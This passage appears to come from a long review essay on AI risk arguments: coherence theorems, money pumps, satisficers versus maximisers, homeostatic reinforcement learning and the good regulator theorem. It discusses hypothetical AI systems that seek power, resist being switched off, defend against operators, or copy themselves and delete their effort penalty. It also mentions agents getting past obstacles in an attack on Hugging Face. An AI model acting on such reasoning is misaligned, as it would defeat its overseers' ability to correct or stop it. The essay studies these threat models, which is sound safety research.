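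His claim that alignment isn't sufficient has better support. One of his examples is a program that directs police patrols, a kind of system Ensign and colleagues studied in 2018. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the records show eleven crimes in one and ten in the other. The program sends the patrol to the first district, where officers record five more crimes. The records now show sixteen against ten, so the patrol goes back, and the gap keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues showed that this can happen even if officers record crime accurately wherever they go. The program doesn't need a harmful goal for this to happen. It only has to predict crime from records that its own predictions have changed.

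Many alignment researchers could accept this. Christiano treats some AI dangers as separate from the problem of getting systems to do what people intend. Alignment can be insufficient and still necessary, and Großmann himself calls it an important form of risk control.

### Satisficing for a whole economy

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems developed in an economy that pursues endless growth are unlikely to serve human wellbeing, because the economy itself doesn't. They even say that developers would be training AI to pursue exponential growth. That doesn't follow, since a company can want growth without giving its systems that goal. Their more modest point, that competition and profit reward speed over safety, doesn't depend on this claim.

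Their alternative is satisficing, in a stricter sense than Simon's. They want society to meet many thresholds at once, without letting a surplus in one make up for a shortfall in another. They take the thresholds from the economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut, a diagram in which the inner ring marks what people need and the outer ring marks what the planet can bear:

sᵢ ≥ floorᵢ for every social need i, and pⱼ ≤ ceilingⱼ for every environmental pressure j

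Keeping a whole society inside the Doughnut resembles Ashby's idea of keeping many essential variables within limits. O'Neill and colleagues say it is harder to imagine a paperclip-style disaster from an AI with this task than from one told to maximise GDP. But the AI could get everyone into the Doughnut by reducing the population, unless a threshold ruled that out. And if it were a maximiser, it would still have reason to seek power, like one guarding the museum's paintings.

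Resource caps are a more practical proposal because they don't depend on any AI system's goals. O'Neill and colleagues suggest limits on data centres' energy use or on computing power. If engineers halve the energy each AI answer takes, and the lower price leads people to ask for three times as many, total energy use rises by 50%. Under a cap at the old level, the number of answers can at most double. A cap limits the total however the systems interact, though it only works if governments enforce it and set it at the right level. It also does little about harms that use few resources, such as manipulation.

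### Whether the economy is itself an optimiser

Defenders of the classic argument can reply that these are still stories about optimisers. Companies pursue profit, a proxy for giving customers something worth having. Investors move money to the most profitable companies, so the market selects for profit much as training selects for high scores. The river is harmed because the objective leaves it out. On this view, the classic diagnosis was right but applies to the economy rather than to a single machine.

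The reply fits Christiano's account well, since he blames "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". It also fits Critch's processes, which are optimisers in the steering sense if they reach the same result no matter who takes part. The grain market, for example, reached the same result despite the scrupulous manager, much as a capable machine reaches its goal despite an obstacle.

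Some harms from interaction involve no harmful optimiser at any level. In the Flash Crash, nothing was steering the market towards lower prices, and prices went back up after a five-second pause. The patrol program isn't steering towards anything either, because a small difference in the early records decides which district it fixes on. However, these two examples fall far short of catastrophe, and the stories that do end in catastrophe mostly involve competition, selection or systems that seek influence.

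A second reply is that well-aligned AI could help people deal with these problems. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman argues that people with fairly aligned systems would immediately use them to make better-aligned ones and largely reverse harms such as manipulation from maximising clicks. He therefore doubts that a long, slow decline is stable, because people would either keep the power to reverse it and do so, or lose almost all control. Christiano is also fairly hopeful, and in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

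Good advice may not be enough, though. An aligned adviser could tell every farm that the river is dying, but a farm that stopped polluting alone would still lose its contract. The advisers would be more useful if they helped the farms negotiate and enforce an agreement, which requires some institution with power over the farms. Advice can also come too late. In the Flash Crash, people had less than five minutes to react to the steepest part of the fall, and an automatic rule stopped the fall before they did.

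### What each side would do

People who see alignment as the main problem would solve it before relying on powerful AI. Großmann quotes MIRI's position that the world should stop AI development until alignment is solved. Shulman's argument suggests a less drastic version, in which developers first make systems aligned enough to help with the rest. Either way, people would fix the economy's bad incentives with the help of trustworthy machines.

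Großmann thinks waiting for a solution could delay measures that people need now. He wants developers to test how AI systems affect one another and society, and to keep monitoring those effects after release. He also wants someone to remain accountable for what each agent does, and developers to agree with institutions on how to respond to problems such as AI agents flooding a public office with applications. LaCroix also wants institutions that let people challenge the objectives of AI systems that affect them. O'Neill and colleagues go further. They would turn the main AI companies into not-for-profit organisations under collective ownership and favour AI tools over autonomous agents.

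These remedies are subject to the same competition they are supposed to control. Christiano expects that a country that slows down alone will rapidly fall behind others economically and militarily. The Chicago exchange could stop E-Mini trading because all of it went through the exchange's own system, but no single body can pause automated companies in dozens of countries.

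## Whether capable systems are pushed towards maximising

A developer that sets out to build a regulator might still end up with a maximiser, if maximisers do better in training or in the market. The best-known argument that capable systems are pushed towards maximising comes from decision theory. According to this argument, any system that doesn't maximise expected utility will throw away things it values, and a very capable system won't do that.

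### The money pump

Suppose a household robot prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples (the example is adapted from AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, 2021). The robot has an apple and £10. A trader offers it a quince for the apple and a penny, and it accepts because it prefers quinces to apples. He then offers a pear for the quince and a penny, and it accepts again. Finally, he offers the original apple for the pear and a penny, and it accepts that too. The robot has its apple back but has lost 3p. If the trader repeats these three trades 333 times, the robot will have only the apple and a penny left.

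Philosophers call this a money pump. Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), requires the victim to know in advance what decisions it will face. Someone who sells a painting for £50 and later learns that it was a Rembrandt has lost money through ignorance, and their preferences may be fine. But if the robot considers only one swap at a time, it will lose its money even when the trader explains the whole plan beforehand.

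Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), describes an argument that writers on AI risk have made. They claim that an agent is liable to lose things for nothing unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. They also claim that advanced AI systems will avoid such losses, so they conclude that these systems will behave like maximisers. Many then infer that the systems will seek power and resist being switched off. Thornley traces the first claim to a 2007 paper by Omohundro.

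### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

People who make this argument often cite a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. Let X ≽ Y mean that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y that it strictly prefers X. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The theorem has four axioms, in which p and q are always strictly between 0 and 1:

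- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every Z and p.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are some p and q for which pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

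Suppose a more sensible robot prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and apples to quinces. We can give an apple a utility of 1 and a quince a utility of 0. To find the utility of a pear, we offer the robot a choice between a guaranteed pear and a lottery that gives an apple with probability p and a quince otherwise. By continuity, it will choose the lottery if p is high enough and the pear if p is low enough. If it switches at p = 0.7, a pear has a utility of 0.7. These three utilities determine its choice between any two lotteries over the three fruits, so Shah describes the theorem as a compact way to summarise an agent's choices.

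Losing money is not part of the theorem, so showing that an agent that avoids sure losses also maximises expected utility requires a money pump for each axiom. The trader's scheme works only against circular preferences, so it can't establish the other axioms. Money-pump arguments also depend on further assumptions about how the agent behaves, so their conclusions are not theorems, as Thornley points out.

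Continuity is especially hard to defend this way. A robot might always pay a penny to remove a risk to a child's life, whether the risk is one in ten or one in a billion. This violates continuity, because no risk is small enough for the robot to keep the penny. It may spend a lot of pennies, but it gets something it wants for each one, so this is not a sure loss. The philosopher Adam Bales discusses cases like this in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, a paper that Harris summarises. Bales rejects the claims that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what a maximiser will do.

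### Shah's construction

Shah's objection is that even if an AI system satisfied every axiom, we would learn almost nothing about what it will do. Take any system, and let H be a complete history of the world, including everything the system does. Then define

U(H) = 1 if every action in H is the one the system would take at that point, and U(H) = 0 otherwise.

The system gets the highest possible score by doing what it was going to do anyway, so the heater and a robot that twitches on the floor are both perfect maximisers of expected utility. Even the fruit robot is one, because its function gives a score of 1 to handing over its pennies. These systems are optimisers only in the describable sense.

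People often have preferences about histories, so appealing to them is less ad hoc than it may look. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a passenger who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, but she wanted the trip.

If utility can depend on whole histories, every system counts as a maximiser. One could avoid this by letting utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, such as which fruit the robot has and how much money. Going round in a circle would then always be a waste. But this would also rule out a preference for visiting Paris or keeping a promise, and Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's preferences would depend only on the present state.

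Shah also asks us to imagine a world without chance, where an AI can predict everything. The theorem then requires little more than that the AI's preferences aren't circular. It would be very surprising if we could infer from this alone that the AI will take over the world. Richard Ngo concluded in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that Shah was broadly right, though he thought the issue was more complex than Shah had suggested.

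None of this shows that advanced AI will be safe. Shah agrees that nobody would deliberately build a superintelligence that only twitches. But that is a fact about what developers want, so an argument that advanced AI is dangerous has to start from such facts rather than from the theorem alone.

### When it helps to call a system a maximiser

Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's logic but thinks it leaves out an important connection. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, he proposes that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected utility maximiser.

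A program can predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" again and again. A program that instead models the world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and selects the one that scores highest on Shah's function would be much longer and no more accurate, so the robot isn't goal-directed. With a chess program, it is usually easier to predict a move by asking which one would help it win than by working through its code by hand. The heater is like the twitching robot, because "0.9 kilowatts for each degree below 20 °C" predicts it perfectly.

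Shah replied that this definition includes too much. Many people without technical knowledge predict their laptops best by imagining that they want something, but these people needn't worry about their laptops taking over the world. This objection works against the version of the definition that depends on what is easiest for a particular person, but less well against the version based on the shortest program, where the observer's ignorance doesn't matter. Another commenter pointed out that to find the shortest program that predicts an AI system, we would need to know a great deal about what the system does, and by then we could probably just check whether it would deceive us.

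The claim that a system is a maximiser is also more informative when we know what the system would do in other situations, at least if we can specify what counts as waste. For example, a bacterium has limited energy and needs food, so it wastes energy if it swims in circles when there is sugar nearby. Biologists can move the sugar and see whether it keeps circling. Shah accepts that coherence theorems have real content in a case like this, but he objects that the abstract argument for danger includes no such details, since its only premise about the AI is that it is intelligent.

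### Coherence as a force

Grace replies that even if a coherent system could behave in any way at all, becoming more coherent might make some kinds of behaviour much more common.

She also denies that a system is coherent just because an observer can make sense of its behaviour. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one enjoying a chat and the other stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. An observer could write a utility function that both couples maximise by staying parked. But the second couple has a conflict, and will probably drive off once they resolve it.

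Grace gives a similar example of an AI assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at first, and still can't attend the morning classes. If the assistant wants to save its owner money, it has a reason to change how it makes these trade-offs. Its makers have the same reason to change it, and an assistant that doesn't make such mistakes may replace it in the market.

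Grace expects these changes to make systems more goal-directed, because an inconsistent system often undoes its own work, just as two drivers with different destinations won't get far in any direction if they keep taking turns at the wheel. She also expects a system to become a more consistent version of what it already was. A system that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a figure such as twelve, and is much less likely to come to strongly value one exact sequence of twitches.

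But she doesn't know how strong the force is. Humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. According to AI Impacts, before a system corrects itself, it has to notice the inconsistency, be likely to lose enough to make the correction worthwhile, treat the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. The fruit robot might fail the third condition by deciding that losing 3p must be good, since it approved of every step.

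Shah largely agrees with Grace about systems that already care about outcomes, but he thinks the weak step is the earlier assumption that an intelligent system must care about outcomes at all. Ngo raises a different objection in a comment on Grace's essay. He doesn't think anyone can yet explain what it means for a real system to be a coherent maximiser. Without an account of goal-directedness, he thinks, a stronger case that systems are pushed towards maximising wouldn't help much.

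Ngo compares utility to the "health points" in a computer game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people die if they suffer enough damage, but a surgeon who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would not learn much about livers. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied that a theory of health points would greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first, and Ngo accepted this. So the theory of expected utility may be useful for comparing choices even if it is a poor guide to how a mind produces them.

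A regulator can become more coherent without starting to maximise anything. In the office where the heater is set to 21 °C and the cooler to 19 °C, the two machines waste energy by working against each other. An owner who notices will set both to 20 °C. The climate system is then more coherent, because it steers towards one temperature instead of two, but it still won't heat the office to 30 °C. Coherence pressure removes conflicts between a system's aims. This may help the system pursue its target more effectively, but it doesn't turn the target into an aim with no upper limit.

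### Options that a system can't rank

Thornley argues that an agent can avoid sure losses without satisfying completeness. He illustrates incomplete preferences with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Many people would have no preference between them, and would still have none if a dollar were added to the egg. This differs from indifference, which is how most people feel about two pots of $10, because an extra dollar on either side would then create a preference. Thornley calls such a lack of preference a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap violates completeness, so no utility function represents its preferences.

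A trader might try to exploit the gap. Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar, and the trader offers the album for both. The agent doesn't prefer what it has, so it may agree. The trader then offers the egg, without the dollar, for the album. If the agent agrees again, it has lost a dollar for nothing. Unlike the fruit robot, which preferred each new fruit to the last, this agent could have refused either swap without going against its preferences.

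Thornley therefore suggests a policy under which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, the agent would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. He proves that this policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness and never requires it to act against its preferences. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows what offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

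This result is useful to anyone who wants a regulator with several essential variables that aren't combined into a total score. The controller of a power grid, for example, might have no exchange rate between a slightly steadier supply and a slightly lower risk of fire. It can still avoid ending up worse off on both by comparing new options with those it has already turned down.

*Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* raises one of two challenges to this picture by targeting the assumption of transitivity. It argues that any plausible decision theory will lead agents with incomplete preferences to violate transitivity if it obeys the principle that an agent shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. These agents would then be open to a money pump that the paper considers more serious than the one used to argue for completeness. Thornley's policy doesn't answer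 this challenge, because his proof assumes transitivity.

The other challenge is practical. In *There are no coherence theorems*, a commenter asked Thornley for an example of a powerful and economically useful system that has incomplete preferences and wouldn't be very stupid, and he replied that he was working on it. People may be a partial example. Another commenter remarked that someone who wants to be rich but refuses to commit murder wouldn't get much richer by assigning murder an exact negative dollar value.

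### Satisficers that become or build maximisers

The coherence argument concerns preferences that conflict with one another. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, gave a separate argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). It concerns a system that can rewrite itself or build another system. If U is what a satisficer cares about, then in general

E(U, given an agent that maximises U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U)

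where E is the expected value. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected U, and a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. So if the satisficer is looking for an easy way to reach its threshold, turning itself into a maximiser may be one.

A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to meet its own threshold. Sally, a satisficer, accepts any option with an expected value of at least nine paperclips. She enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer, she will take the nine, so before the toss she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below her threshold. If she becomes a maximiser before the toss, she will hold out for ten and can expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, which meets it.

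Sally has this problem only because she decides one step at a time. If she chose a complete plan before the toss, she could plan to refuse the nine and wouldn't have to rewrite herself. She would act like a maximiser in this game, but only because her threshold equals the value of the best available plan. With a threshold of 8.5, she could keep behaving as she did before.

Armstrong's title also overstates his argument. If a satisficer would meet its threshold without changing, it has no reason either to become a maximiser or to avoid becoming one. The same indifference lets a satisficing factory manager strip the telephone lines.

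A satisficer's behaviour depends on how one defines its threshold. A satisficer that needs nine *expected* paperclips would accept a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of winning 10¹⁰¹ of them, because the expected number is ten. If its utility were instead capped at nine, so that further paperclips added nothing, it would prefer nine paperclips for certain to this gamble. But it would then be a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and Armstrong warns that it might keep recounting its paperclips to become more certain that it has enough.

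Having several thresholds makes it harder to find a harmful shortcut, since a machine that maximised one quantity would probably ruin the others. Armstrong replied that one can combine the thresholds. If a system needs U₁ to exceed N₁ and U₂ to exceed N₂, it can track

U₃ = min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂)

and aim for an expected U₃ above zero. A machine that maximised U₃ would look after both quantities. A commenter pointed out that it would also find it harder to neglect things that nobody had listed, because many of them are connected to things on the list. This is some protection, but nobody knows how much.

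A regulator that wouldn't change itself might still build a maximiser to help it. In a comment on Pihlakas's proposal for homeostatic agents, a critic describes an AI that is designed to keep exactly 100 paperclips in a bin. It also receives a small penalty for every thought and action, so it doesn't build a fortress around the bin. But it could rent a server, copy its own code, and delete the penalty from the copy. The copy would then keep working to raise the chance of there being 100 paperclips from 99.99% to 99.9999%.

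Pihlakas answers that set points are necessary for safety but may not be sufficient. He disputes the assumption that making the copy has no downside for the original. A properly designed agent has many needs, and any damage the copy does to them while building its fortress counts against making the copy. He also thinks a helper should treat the fortress as one project among several, each with diminishing returns, so that it eventually stops building walls and does something else. He holds the original agent responsible for whatever its helpers do.

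This reply is convincing for harms that affect something on the agent's list, but not for others, such as a fortress that blocks a neighbour's road. Responsibility doesn't cover those other harms unless the designers make the agent care about responsibility. They would also have to define "helper" broadly enough to include a company the agent hires or a person it persuades.

Unlike the pressure for coherence, this pressure does push systems towards maximising. But it applies only if the agent can produce a maximiser with little effort and nothing in its own criteria counts against doing so. Designers can influence both conditions.

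### What training selects

Yudkowsky has replied to Shah that strange utility functions are irrelevant in practice, because developers train AI systems with reinforcement learning in environments that grade later outcomes. A system that traded fruit in circles would score badly, so training would remove whatever made it do so, including any supposed preference for going in circles. He thinks evolution did the same to animals, which mostly behave as if they could rank their desires. As evidence, he cites the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents got past one obstacle after another.

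Others replied that coherence supports only one part of Yudkowsky's argument, which is that a very competent system that cares only about outcomes will tend to seek resources and avoid interference. Yudkowsky also has to show that the system will care only about outcomes. Training on graded results is a good reason to expect something like that, but it depends on how developers work, which they could change. The Hugging Face attack is evidence of persistence, but a satisficer that hadn't yet reached its threshold could be just as persistent.

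One critic imagines a classroom in which teenagers trade pretend shares. They want the prices to show funny numbers such as 666 and don't care how much pretend money they end up with, so they make trades that look absurd to anyone who cares about profit. Someone replied that these teenagers would soon run out of money and the few who traded for profit would then control the prices. Both have a point, because the market reduces these teenagers' influence without changing what they want. Training can go further than a market by changing the AI system itself.

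A trained system also has to fit in a computer. Shah's function allows a separate, arbitrary response to every history. After 300 yes-or-no observations there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible histories, far too many to store a response for each. A real system therefore has to use simpler rules, but a simple rule isn't necessarily a goal, as the heater shows.

How far training pushes towards maximising depends on the score. If developers train a system to earn as much as possible in a simulated market, more profit always scores higher, so they will select whatever earns more. If they train it to fix programs that either pass a test or fail, a fix that passes gets no extra credit for being elaborate. The system can still gain by passing more often. Over 10,000 attempts, raising its success rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 90 passes, but raising it from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only nine. So the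 pressure for greater certainty continues but weakens, and a modest penalty for time or computing power could outweigh it.

Training can also reward a system for acquiring resources even if the system never plans to acquire them. A commenter on Shah's essay imagines a chess program that learns how widely to search at each stage of the game. When it searches very widely at the start, it uses up the computer's memory, and the operating system shuts down other programs. The chess program then has more memory and plays better, so training reinforces the wide early search. The program has no representation of the other programs and no goal of stopping them. A programmer could prevent this by limiting the program's memory, but only if they anticipated the problem.

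### Demand for autonomous agents

Even if training didn't favour goal-directed systems, customers might. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues that people who build AI as a tool will face pressure to turn it into an agent. A tool gives advice and leaves the decision to a person, while an agent acts. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps that each take the AI one second. An agent finishes in about 17 minutes, but if a person spends 30 seconds checking each step, the checking alone takes more than eight hours.

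Branwen adds that agents can become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to look at, which experiments to run and how to use their computing power. For example, a system that picks its own practice problems may learn faster than one that works through a fixed list.

Shah's counterexample is a route planner such as Google Maps, which finds good plans for people to carry out and doesn't try to gain power. A critic replied that this works only because the planner is confined to a model that people gave it. The critic doubts that human involvement would make much difference for a system that can learn about anything. On this view, people who follow a plan they can't understand are only carrying out the machine's decisions, while people who do understand it might as well approve it and let the machine carry it out. But approving a plan in advance is a real safeguard because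 a person can reject it, and many customers will want to keep that option when mistakes are serious.

Most of this demand is for competence and independence. Someone who asks an agent to book a holiday for under £1,000 wants it to deal with a cancelled flight without waking them up. They don't want it to bargain with hotels for three weeks to save another pound, or to hack the airline. A satisficer that handled obstacles well would suit them. An investment fund, however, might want a system that keeps trying to increase profits no matter how high they are, and the people harmed wouldn't be the system's customers.

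Fear of other people's AI could also create demand for powerful goal-directed agents. One of Shah's critics argues that defenders would need them because protecting the world from dangerous systems would require long and sophisticated plans. The agents' purpose would be limited to keeping the risk of attack below some level. But they would need to outplan any opponent, and a government that felt threatened might be reluctant to tell them when the risk was low enough.

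## Whether a powerful regulator differs from an optimiser

Agents that defended the world from dangerous AI would combine a regulator's goal with an optimiser's planning. There is little mathematical reason to think that a regulator's goal makes a system safer regardless of how the system pursues it, because staying close to a set point can be the same goal as maximising reward.

### Reward as a return to the set point

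*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposes that an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its set points. This proposal joins physiologists' theory of how bodies correct departures from their set points with learning theorists' theory of how animals come to repeat whatever brings them reward. The learning theory had not explained what makes something rewarding.

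They describe an animal's condition by a list of variables, h₁, h₂ and so on, such as its temperature and blood sugar. The drive, D, is the distance of these variables from their set points, h*:

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The constants n and m determine how steeply the drive rises as the variables move away. The reward for a step is the fall in drive during that step:

rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

Food is therefore rewarding to a hungry animal, and too much food is a punishment. Animals also care less about rewards that come later. Let γ be a number between 0 and 1, and let a reward count γ times as much for each step of delay. The discounted sum of rewards is then

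Σ γᵗrₜ = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after D₀ appears twice. D₁, for example, appears once as −D₁ and once as +γD₁, which together make −(1 − γ)D₁. Collecting the terms in this way gives

Σ γᵗrₜ = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹Dₜ

where the sum on the right starts at t = 1. The animal can't change D₀, its drive at the start, and 1 − γ is positive. So the behaviour that makes the discounted rewards as large as possible also makes the discounted deviations as small as possible. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point, and the same algebra works for endless paths if the drive stays within some limit.

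Suppose a room is at 17 °C, its set point is 20 °C, the drive is the difference in degrees, and γ is 0.9. A heater that brings the room to 19 °C in one step and 20 °C in the next earns 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9. The formula also gives 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 2.9. A heater that warms the room by one degree a step earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. One that lets the room cool to 10 °C in one step and brings it to 20 °C in the next earns −7 + 0.9 × 10 = 2.

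Without discounting, γ is 1 and all three heaters earn exactly 3, because the later recovery cancels any earlier loss. A learner with these rewards would have no reason to avoid chilling the occupant first. Keramati and Gutkin use this result to explain why animals discount the future. For engineers, it means that a system with the right set points could still behave dangerously because of its discount factor, which is independent of them.

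A utility function can have a target in the middle of its range. The drive equation extends this to behaviour over time, and it works in both directions. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, which builds on the same theory, uses a learning algorithm that maximises the discounted sum of future rewards. Such an algorithm searches for a maximiser, but training may produce a set of reflexes that merely score well. If we know only that a system has set points, we can't tell whether it is a maximiser or a set of reflexes.

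Adding a small bonus to the reward can also have the same effect as changing the set point. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, for tasty food. If the drive is the square of the deviation, and each portion raises the variable by K, the reward for each portion is exactly what it would be without the bonus if the set point were higher by T/(2K). Suppose a heater is set to 20 °C, each burst warms the room by 0.5 °C, and its makers add a bonus of 2 per burst to encourage prompt service. The rewards for heating then match a set point that is 2/(2 × 0.5) = 2 °C higher, or 22 °C.

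### The good regulator theorem

Carlsmith's dangerous planner models the world well enough to predict what people will do. If every successful regulator needed a model of its surroundings, a powerful one would already have part of what makes an optimiser dangerous. A well-known theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) seems to prove that every successful regulator does need such a model.

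Their theorem concerns a system in some state S, a regulator that makes a response R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. They count regulation as successful if the outcome is as predictable as possible. They measure this by the entropy

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose the weather is equally likely to be mild, cold or freezing, and a heater has a low, a medium and a high setting. The matching setting always brings the room to 20 °C. One heater chooses correctly on mild and cold days, but on freezing days it chooses at random between high and medium, and medium leaves the room at 15 °C. The room is then at 20 °C five times in six and at 15 °C one time in six, so the entropy of its temperature is about 0.65 bits. If the heater always chose high on freezing days, the entropy would be zero.

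The proof generalises this example. If a regulator mixes two responses to the same state and they lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall, so it can't be the best regulator. If the two responses lead to the same outcome, mixing them doesn't change the entropy, but Conant and Ashby regard it as unnecessary complexity. The simplest of the best regulators therefore makes one fixed response to each state of the system.

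The good regulator theorem is much weaker than the title of the original paper suggests. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that a thermostat could hold a room at 350 °F (about 177 °C) with near certainty and count as successful, because the theorem measures success by low entropy, which only means that the outcome is predictable. The word "model" is also misleading. A regulator satisfies the theorem if its response follows from the system's state by a fixed rule, and the rule may be to do the same thing in every state. A heater with only one setting follows such a rule, but nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. The theorem also doesn't cover every good regulator, since a more complicated one that mixes equivalent responses can be just as successful.

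Commenters on that explanation disagree about whether the theorem applies to thermostats. The proof assumes that the regulator can see the state of the system, such as the weather, but a room thermostat measures only the outcome, the room's temperature. The explanation's author replied that one can treat the process as a series of short steps, in which the thermostat responds to the last outcome. The critic thought this hid the feedback loop instead of explaining it.

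Conant and Ashby call a regulator error-controlled if it responds to a deviation that has already happened, and cause-controlled if it responds to whatever is about to produce one. A cow has both kinds of regulation. If its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But if someone blows ice-cold air past the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because the nerves in its skin have already detected the cold. Conant and Ashby say that their theorem covers both kinds, but that a cause-controlled regulator is a model of the system in a stronger sense.

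The simple heater is error-controlled, which means it heats only when the room is below 20 °C, so on a freezing day it leaves the room slightly cold. A heater with an outdoor thermometer could instead supply 0.1 kilowatts for every degree the outside air is below 20 °C. At 0 °C outside, it would supply 2 kilowatts and hold the room at exactly 20 °C. It needs the figure of 0.1 because that is the rate at which this particular house loses heat. The figure is a very small model of the house, and it becomes wrong as soon as someone opens a window. The error-controlled heater has no such figure, but it responds to the open window because the room gets colder.

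### A version that covers every regulator

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) changes the definition of having a model, and so proves a theorem that applies to every good regulator, including those that work by feedback.

An observer decides which combined states of the machine and its surroundings count as good. The machine is a good regulator if there is at least one collection of good states that the machine and its surroundings never leave once they are in it. The observer can then match each internal state of the machine with every state of the surroundings that can occur alongside it in this collection. For example, suppose a working thermostat's switch is on only when the room is between 18 and 20 °C, and off only when the room is between 20 and 22 °C. Whenever the switch is on, the observer can describe the thermostat as "believing"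 that the room is between 18 and 20 °C.

Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently. After each sensor reading, the machine's new belief allows for every situation that fits both its old belief and the reading, and it allows for only good situations. The proof covers machines that work in separate time steps and without chance.

The belief may be trivial, however. A doorstop has one internal state and no sensors, so its "belief" is always that the door is where a working doorstop would keep it. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective who eliminates suspects and whose beliefs depend closely on what witnesses say. They place many systems between the two. They also reject the advice Conant and Ashby drew from their own theorem, that anyone designing a regulator should start by building a model.

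Neither theorem shows that a successful regulator must understand its surroundings, let alone the people who might switch it off. Error control works for heating a room because a slightly cold room does little harm. But if a single deviation would be fatal, as it might be in a nuclear reactor, the regulator has to act before anything goes wrong, so it needs some way to predict what will happen.

### An exact number of paperclips

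Bostrom argued that a modest target might not make his paperclip machine safe. If its owners tell it to make exactly a million paperclips, it could still have a use for the rest of the planet, because it can never be certain that it has finished. It may have miscounted, or its memory of making the paperclips may be false. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on how such goals go wrong, uses a target of only ten paperclips. Even then, becoming a little more certain is always worth more to the machine than stopping.

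Suppose the machine's utility is 1 if there are exactly a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then the probability that it has succeeded. Suppose also that the chance of an error is one in a thousand after the first count, one in a million after a second count by a different method, and one in a billion after a third. The second count raises expected utility from 0.999 to 0.999999, a gain of 0.000999. The third adds only 0.000000999, but this is still more than zero.

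Limiting the number of paperclips doesn't limit the machine's effort. After counting them a third time, it might build better scanners, then defences against anyone who might switch it off before it has finished checking.

The gain from each further count shrinks so fast that even a tiny penalty on effort would stop the counting. If the penalty is 0.0001 per count, the machine will do the second count but not the third. If it is a hundred thousand times smaller, the machine will still stop after the third. Endless counting therefore looks easier to prevent than it may seem from Bostrom's account, at least if the machine can't avoid the penalty or build a helper that is exempt from it.

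But a penalty on effort does much less to restrain the machine when the risk to its goal is large. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the operators will switch the machine off before it has made the last paperclip. Preventing this would raise its expected utility by about 0.1, a thousand times the penalty for a count. Diminishing returns therefore protect people when the machine has almost succeeded, but not if its model identifies them as the main obstacle.

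An ordinary factory could have the same target. A sensor counts the paperclips on a tray, and a machine runs until the count reaches a million. If someone takes a handful, the count drops and the machine starts again. If the sensor is faulty, the tray will hold slightly too many paperclips or too few. The machine still stops when the count reaches a million, because no part of it estimates the chance of an error.

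### Regulation as an objective and as a mechanism

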